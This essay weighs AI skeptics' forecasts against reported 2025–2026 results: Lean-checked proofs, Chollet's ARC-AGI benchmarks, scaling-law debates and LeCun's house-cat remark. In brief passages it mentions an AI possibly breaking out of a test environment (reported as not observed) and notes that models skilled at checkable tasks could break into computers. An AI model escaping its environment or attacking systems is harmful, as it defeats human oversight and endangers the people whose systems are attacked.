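An olympiad problem has a known solution, and a good student can find it in an hour or two. Open problems are a stronger test, if they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing answers online, as Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. The false claim gave skeptics good reason to distrust the next announcement.

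In May 2026, an OpenAI model did produce a new result. It disproved what mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years about another Erdős question, how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus began his post that month, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, by calling the result "clearly impressive". A July essay in Quanta, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), still put "reasoning" in quotation marks, but conceded that this might by then seem churlish.

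OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a result. The company says it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, too little to run anything like the 10,000 agents that had worked on Navier–Stokes. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most were general proofs.

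Some people dismissed the release because the results had no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) agreed that he knew of no direct applications, but replied that these critics misunderstood how mathematics progresses and eventually helps the rest of science.

On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same day, Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number.

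Alpöge says that he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the work toward an area where he might combine two ideas, and that Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end (summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with an expert, while the October results are better evidence of what one can do with little help. However, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of those results.

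### What a computer-checked proof rules out

The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in code. A program then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this check is far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

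Lean rejects a proof if any step has the wrong sign, skips a case or relies on something that merely sounds right, and it checks every line equally strictly, even when there are 17 million. If the theorem was also unproved beforehand, the model can't have copied the proof from its training data. The two main suspicions behind the earlier studies, that models memorize answers and that they fake arguments, therefore don't apply to the finished proof.

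Two other kinds of error are still possible. The checking program could have a bug, so mathematicians ran the Riemann proof through several independently written checkers. The theorem in the code could also differ from the intended one, for example if someone left out a condition and proved an easier statement without noticing. Lean can't detect this, so people have to read the definitions and the final statement. The organization that develops Lean and the one that supports its main library endorsed the Riemann result a day after the announcement. OpenAI had supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October results, but four days after that release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the original problems.

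A proof can also be checked without anyone understanding it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### "A clever leveraging of Lean"

Marcus responded to the October manuscripts within a day. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or "just a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" in a field where answers can be verified, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had not described its procedure or the system's design, training or failure rate. The failure rate became known within days, but most of the other details did not.

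Checkable fields deserve separate treatment because when a program can mark the answers, a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from each mark without human help. Nobody has a program that can mark a business strategy or a research question in the same way. Models might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and programming while improving much more slowly at everything else. The open-ended research test that Narayanan and Kapoor helped run fits this pattern, since the agent did all the engineering but its papers were poor.

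Parts of this argument are older than the results. In 2023, Kambhampati's group was already pairing language models with outside programs that check their plans, and in 2024 the group recommended this as safer and cheaper than o1. Anyone who held that view had reason to expect models to do well wherever a reliable checker exists. Marcus had been calling for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems since at least 2020, and Lean is a symbolic system. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmark scores dates from 2025, before any of the research results.

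However, the critics had not discounted failures in the same way. Answers in Blocksworld, school arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi can all be checked, yet researchers drew conclusions about reasoning in general from poor results on them. Apple's second paper, from June 2025, was the most careful of these. Its limitations section described the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and warned that the findings might not carry over to fields where nobody can check each step. By that standard, the puzzle failures were no better evidence about general reasoning than the proofs are.

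A critic could defend the difference in treatment, because a single failure on an easy problem refutes the claim that models reason reliably about everything, and no number of successes in mathematics could establish it. This is correct, but several of the critics had come close to claiming that models can't reason at all, and a single clear success refutes that. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine uses logical steps to achieve a "novel" goal. Proving an open problem is a novel goal, and Lean confirms that the steps are logical. A critic could still say that the model found the proof by some process other than reasoning, but the dispute would then be about the word "reasoning" and not about what models can do.

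Neither Kambhampati nor any of the Apple researchers seems to have published a view on the 2026 proofs. The Apple team's known replies to critics are the appendices to its two papers, where it defends its original conclusions.

"No generality whatsoever" now looks too strong. Deep Blue could only play chess, but OpenAI described the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model, and Claude, which helped with the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and answers ordinary questions. Gemini and GPT-5, the models in the planning results, are not specialized planners either. The evidence supports a narrower version of the reply, that skill in fields where answers can be checked has spread widely among those fields but less reliably to others.

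Even if the narrower version is true, a model that is brilliant only where success can be measured could do a great deal of harm. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and so is much of the programming that goes into building better AI. None of the four studies named a result that would make its authors worry about such harm. The only condition in this area that anyone connected with danger is the one Aaronson attributes to his colleagues, that AI might solve a Millennium Problem, and it did not specify whether the solution should be checkable.

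## François Chollet's abstraction puzzles

New models passed most of the planning and arithmetic tests within a year or two. François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, wanted a test that developers could not beat just by adding training data, and he published one in 2019. He has replaced it twice since, and a third replacement is due in early 2027.

### Skill and intelligence

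In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. They had been comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. But a developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so the score doesn't show how well the system copes with anything new.

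His full formula is long, but the main idea fits on one line:

*intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)*

Priors are what the system knew before it started the task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system learned from. Suppose two systems have priors worth 90 units and reach the same skill on the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 1,000. The formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 100 for the first system and 1,090 for the second, so the first system's intelligence score is about eleven times as high.

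Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result, and no general method can find that length. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

Critics have mostly objected to how much Chollet wants his definition to cover. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that people mean only that by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may tie AGI so closely to one kind of puzzle that a test measures only aptitude for those puzzles.

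### A puzzle from the first set

Chollet's paper came with about a thousand puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. One puzzle begins with this pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
Input          Output
. . . . . .    . . . . . .
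. . G . . .    . . G . . .
. G . G . .    . G Y G . .
. . G . G .    . . G Y G .
. . . G . .    . . . G . .
. . . . . .    . . . . . .
```

1. The green cells have stayed where they were, and two black cells have turned yellow.
2. Both of those cells have green on all four sides, so a solver might guess that this is the rule.
3. Other pairs in the puzzle show larger areas inside green outlines. These turn yellow too, even in the middle, where a cell has no green neighbor. Areas whose outline has a gap stay black.
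4. The rule must therefore be to fill whatever green encloses. The solver applies it to a new grid and has to get every cell right.

The puzzles use no language and require only knowledge that Chollet thought people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count, and what "inside" means. He kept some of the puzzles secret for official testing.

### Three versions

Language models did very badly at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted. Programs written for the puzzles did better. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about a fifth of them by searching through combinations of simple grid operations. In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. Within ten days, ARC Prize reported a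 record of 39%.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% that December within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same rate, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle. ARC Prize later raised its estimates. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5. Researchers at New York University had found that the average person solved about 64% of the harder public puzzles.

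ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but used puzzles that were harder to solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The table's last column combines data from ARC Prize's *Results* page and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

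| Version | How people did | AI scores soon after release | Best AI score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% on average, on the harder public puzzles | 0% for GPT-3, about 20% for the best special-purpose program | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average; at least two people solved each puzzle | 3% for o3 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | Below 1% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard setup |

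The low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 can reflect inefficiency as well as failure. The benchmark divides the number of actions taken by the second-best person on a first attempt by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when that person needed 10 therefore scores 1% for the level. The models also made real mistakes. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize found the same three kinds of error across 160 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%.

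The software around a model also makes a large difference to its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticized the official setup for discarding the model's reasoning between moves. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense the record of a long game. The criticism was fair, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

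ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other uses an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with the adapter but 70.3% without it, Faisal reports, while Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record in the standard setup at 81.2%.

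Astra therefore learns these games more efficiently than most people when efficiency is measured by action count, but not when it is measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Chollet's formula includes prior knowledge but not actions or dollars, and Astra's training gave it an enormous amount of prior knowledge. No ARC score can show how much of a result comes from that knowledge and how much from learning on the spot.

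The suspicion that companies got their ARC scores simply by using more computing power is plausible for o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But computing power is a less likely explanation for progress in the contest, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. The best program's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), to 91.25% in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics chips. Several copies of a freely available language model, compressed to fit, wrote and tested programs for each puzzle.

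### Mitchell's ConceptARC

A solver can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In the puzzle above, the rule "fill any black cell that has green on all four sides" gives the right answer for the first pair but fails on larger enclosures.

Melanie Mitchell, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity speculative, built ConceptARC with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard in 2023 to test whether a solver has grasped a concept. It groups deliberately easy puzzles by concept, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. A solver who understands the concept should solve the whole group, while one relying on a shortcut should fail on some variations. People solved 91% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 solved 33% in a later test by Mitchell's group under conditions more favorable to the model.

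In a 2025 study, Mitchell's group asked reasoning models, including o3, to state the rule for each puzzle as well as give the answer. When the researchers gave the grids as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but the rules they stated relied on surface features more often than people's rules did. When the researchers gave the grids as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although many of them stated the intended rule and then applied it badly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images.

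The rule a model states may not be the one it used, as Kambhampati's warning about models' written reasoning suggests, and the same could be true of people. The study also predates the 2026 models. Shortcuts are less likely to explain Astra's results, since a player who misunderstands a game will usually waste moves, and Astra wasted few. ARC Prize observed it reducing unfamiliar games to compact logical rules and inventing shorthand to track them. But *PotARCin* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule on closely related puzzles.

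### What Chollet said a solution would show

In 2019 Chollet thought that people could program a machine that solved ARC as well as humans do with only a handful of examples, and that it could do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He also called the test a work in progress and listed its weaknesses, including that nobody had yet shown that it measured what he intended.

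In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% on the ARC puzzles would be AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, but he wanted the model not to have trained on material designed to anticipate the test. Six months later o3 scored above 80% in its more expensive run. It did not clearly meet his condition, because OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles. Chollet had, however, published that set for training.

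Chollet immediately responded that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January 2025 he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest test of its kind that he could have designed. He wrote that passing it showed that a system had more than zero ability to handle the unfamiliar, but indicated rather little about how close the system was to human intelligence.

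In 2019, and even in June 2024, he had said a solution would mean much more than this, and he did not attribute the difference to having overrated the test. It is the closest he came to moving the goalposts. The later results also fit his original view better than the revised one. According to Faisal, ARC Prize itself now says that the 2026 mathematical proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration.

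The new versions are easier to defend. In December 2024, three months before ARC-AGI-2 was released, Chollet predicted that o3 would score below 30% on it, and o3 scored about 3% at a medium setting. ARC Prize had already been working on ARC-AGI-3 for six months when it called ARC-AGI-2 "undefeated" in its 2025 results. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published with the new version, explains that the format changed because companies can train directly on large collections of similar puzzles, so even a carefully made fixed set loses its value. Chollet's 2019 argument about buying skill therefore applies to his own test too.

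ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was telling reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. ARC Prize's reason was that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are legitimate revisions because the designers explained the old test's failure, committed to the new one in advance and had given readers reason to expect it.

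ARC-AGI-4 is more doubtful. According to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Knoop said in the week of Astra's release that it will focus on invention. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He has kept to that criterion, and all three versions so far follow it. Ordinary people do not find it easy to come up with a genuinely new idea, though. If most people fail ARC-AGI-4, it may still be a useful test, but failing it will not show that a machine falls short of Chollet's standard.

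Each version of the benchmark has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most fifteen months, and Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months.

### How his forecast for AGI changed

In the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, mainly by drawing the whole field into language models. TechRadar reprinted the remark two years later (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*), a month after an OpenAI system had saturated the third version of his test.

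Chollet could reply that reasoning models are a separate invention. ARC Prize (2025) had ranked them as an advance on par with the language model itself, and maintained that AGI still needed new ideas. Astra's tendency to turn games into symbolic rules also resembles what Chollet had long said deep learning lacked. But the companies achieved these results by training language models further, a line of research he had called a detour.

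Chollet has revised his forecasts more openly than most skeptics of language models. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. In February 2026 he expected a leading model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted it, and Astra did so in seven months. That September he said progress was "twice as fast" as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

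### His views on danger

Chollet gave his reasons for doubting a catastrophe before he released ARC, in a 2017 essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brilliant mind without them could do little. He also argued that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, where researchers use discoveries to build better instruments and make more discoveries. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly steady, because the remaining problems get harder and a larger field is harder to coordinate. He expected self-improving AI to face the same obstacles.

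The next year, in *What worries me about AI*, Chollet wrote that he did fear one use of the technology, the mass manipulation of people by the algorithms that choose what they see online. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he said that intelligence has no goals of its own. He argued that someone would have to deliberately combine it with autonomy and goals to build a dangerous system.

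Chollet never said that he would worry once a machine solved ARC. He offered prize money to anyone who could build one, which suggests that he didn't see it as a warning sign. He treated solving ARC as a condition for believing that AGI was getting closer, and when systems met it, he changed his estimate of when AGI would arrive. ARC was a condition for concern only for people who cited models' low scores as a reason not to worry about AGI, and they now need another reason.

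The AI-assisted speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic is more direct evidence against Chollet's calm, because he expected steady progress, although a doubling at one company is far from an explosion. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover what a game rewards, not whether it chooses its own aims, and ARC Prize says it saw no sign of Astra trying to break out of the test environment. The foundation is now considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement. A result from such a test would bear on Chollet's 2017 argument in a way that no ARC score has. He does not appear to have said since Astra whether the faster progress has changed his view of the danger.

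## Predictions that deep learning would stop improving

Chollet called language models a detour, but he did not predict that they would stop improving. Gary Marcus came closer to predicting that in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in 2022. Developers build language models with deep learning, which means training a large network of simple units on data instead of writing rules for it. A lasting stall in progress would have given risk skeptics a good reason not to worry, since most accounts of an AI catastrophe require systems far more capable than those of 2022.

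### What Marcus claimed in March 2022

The article contains three claims:

1. *Scaling would not bring understanding or reliability.* Companies were building larger models and training them on more text. Marcus objected that this improved how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He cited research in which larger models faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found them more fluent but no more trustworthy.
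2. *Scaling might stop working.* He called the so-called scaling laws "mere observations" that might not hold forever. Deep learning, he wrote, might already be running into its limits, and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".
3. *AI would need symbols.* Ordinary software applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. Marcus wanted hybrids of this and deep learning. He pointed to a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

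Only the second claim is about progress slowing down, and Marcus hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". The title has no hedge.

### How a scaling law works

A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gives "chocolate" 50%, its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 25%, the loss is about 1.39. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text.

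A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known ones in 2020. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. If that percentage were 10%, a loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. Each improvement is smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much computing power.

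A scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so they don't show that it has failed. It fails only if the loss falls by less than the law predicts. Marcus was right that nothing guarantees the law will hold, and that it doesn't predict which abilities will come with a given loss.

### GPT-4 and the disappointments of 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the article. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of roughly 37%, and GPT-4 roughly 40%.

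The difference in ability was nevertheless large. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it, against 113 for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Models of GPT-4's generation also handled the cranberry juice question that Marcus's article had used to illustrate GPT-3's unreliability. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter later objected that such a significant advance so soon afterwards did not look like a wall.

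The article's prediction looked more accurate in late 2024. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

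Figures that OpenAI published two years later support these reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI changed how its models divide text during that time, which may distort the comparison.

Testing a scaling law requires training larger models, so a flat curve doesn't show that the law broke. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. GPT-4.5 was larger, and Mowshowitz treats it as the exception to the flat stretch, as a scaling law would predict.

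### Reasoning models and GPT-5

Progress came from another stage of training instead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. (Epoch's September 2026 data give 129 and 147.)

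At least at OpenAI in those years, scaling up pretraining was not enough by itself, which supports one of Marcus's claims. But his claim that deep learning had hit a wall was wrong, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same network and so is also deep learning.

Talk of a plateau returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, had compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. Many users were disappointed, some demanded GPT-4o back, and Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

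On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the trend line for that day is at 150.07. Epoch fitted the line later and included GPT-5 in the data, so nobody could have made this comparison at the time. The most likely reason for the disappointment is that people compared GPT-5 with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although OpenAI had released several strong models in between. More frequent releases make each step look smaller even if progress is just as fast. GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which was two months old, but scores were rising by about 2.3 points every two months.

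### The index since 2024

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, the best score overall has risen by about 14 points a year.

| Released | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 |
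| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI announced the last of these scores in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. The trend for that week was about 168, and the upper end of the 90% prediction interval was about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the expected range, about five months ahead of the trend.

The size of a point depends on Epoch's statistical model, so a gain of ten points near 170 may not be the same amount of progress as a gain of ten near 130. METR uses a more concrete measure, how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this time had been doubling about every seven months, but that for recent models it has doubled about every three and a half. The recent rate is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

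It is less clear whether progress will keep speeding up. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The blogger suspects that each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the speedups may not recur, though both companies kept improving at the faster rate afterwards.

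### The fall in loss since early 2026

Pretraining has also started improving quickly again. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If computing power had grown at a steady rate, a scaling law would have predicted a gradual slowdown.

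The improvement may have less dramatic explanations than a new era of progress. The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the company could then use computing power it had not yet put into larger training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data were limited.

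Kaplan, whose scaling laws Marcus had criticized, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December, he published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time. Data from a second company make it less likely that the improvement is only a quirk of OpenAI's code, but they don't explain why OpenAI's curve bent so sharply.

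A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also does not mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why the loss broke from its trend when the Epoch index did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. The index also depends on much more than pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that scores still rise among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, about half as fast as the scores of the best freely downloadable reasoning models.

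Raschka concludes from OpenAI's chart that pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it is a fair description of 2026.

A shortage of data could still cause a plateau. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models depend on data in the same way, pretraining could stall once companies can no longer get better training data from the internet, unless text written by AI can replace it. Patel and Han did not test whether it can, and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

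### Marcus's defense

Marcus has stood by the article. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024) that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". He restated the argument about scaling in Fortune (2025) and recalled that Altman, Elon Musk, Yann LeCun and others had publicly ridiculed him for it.

In early 2025 Marcus conceded that the article had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. He called the article "bang on" in most other respects, including on continued trouble with reasoning and hallucination. On 9 May 2026 he wrote that its substance was "100% correct".

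Marcus's latest known statement on the article is from 26 May 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had posted a parable in which neighbors commiserate with an AI developer because deep learning is hitting a wall. Marcus replied that "Neurosymbolic AI is saving deep learning from hitting the wall", exactly as he had said it would. Neurosymbolic AI is another name for the hybrids he favors.

The evidence supports him on reliability. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. These mistakes are much subtler than GPT-3's mistake of treating grape juice as deadly, so reliability has improved, but users who need every answer to be right still can't rely on that.

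The claim about hybrids is harder to assess. Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs its code in an interpreter and works inside a conventional program that manages its actions. His definition was already broad enough to include it in 2022, when he counted DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves, and described Google Search as a mixture of the two approaches. But a definition that includes a search engine makes the prediction easy to fulfill, because almost any useful AI product will run some ordinary software.

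A better test is how well a model performs without tools. In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools and still solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planner. Marcus had written in 2022 that symbols were much better suited to reasoning through complex scenarios. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has an interest in making this claim, but the planning results support it.

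However, when Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability, it found none in one of them, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no external tools. Performance on the test kept improving at its earlier rate. Marcus could cite the lack of acceleration as evidence that tools are responsible for much of the recent progress. Epoch suggests another explanation, that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind.

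Marcus also says that critics misremember the article, and that it was not about "AI's potential upper limits" but about why purely scaling language models would not produce AGI. This is partly right. He does argue for hybrids in the article, and he writes that he is more optimistic about AI than he had been in 40 years. But he also suggests that deep learning was already close to its limits. When others in the field had begun to agree with the article's phrase "diminishing returns", Marcus took credit for coining it in an interview with Communications of the ACM. His taking credit for foreseeing a slowdown is hard to reconcile with his claim that readers were wrong to expect one.

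He can fairly reply that he meant the limits of one method. But a reader who believed the article in March 2022 would have expected little from larger language models until researchers redesigned them around symbols, and GPT-4 would have surprised them.

Marcus set no condition for concern in the article, and he was worried about AI anyway, so he has not gone back on a commitment. But he now describes the argument without its least successful part, the suggestion that progress was about to slow. He gave no date or measure for that suggestion, so it can't be scored as his later wagers can, and nobody can say exactly when it failed.

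## Cat-level intelligence, self-driving cars and AI doctors

Marcus never said what would show that deep learning had reached its limits. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni set conditions that people can judge by watching machines in homes, on roads and in clinics. LeCun wants to see at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anyone treats controlling superhuman AI as urgent. Etzioni published four warning signs in 2020 and said what they would mean, which makes his article the clearest case of a skeptic setting conditions in advance.

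### LeCun's house cat

In May 2024 the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that this was not urgent until somebody had at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to design a machine that could outsmart a house cat. That October he explained the cat comparison in a Wall Street Journal interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and he thought the leading AI systems had none of these.

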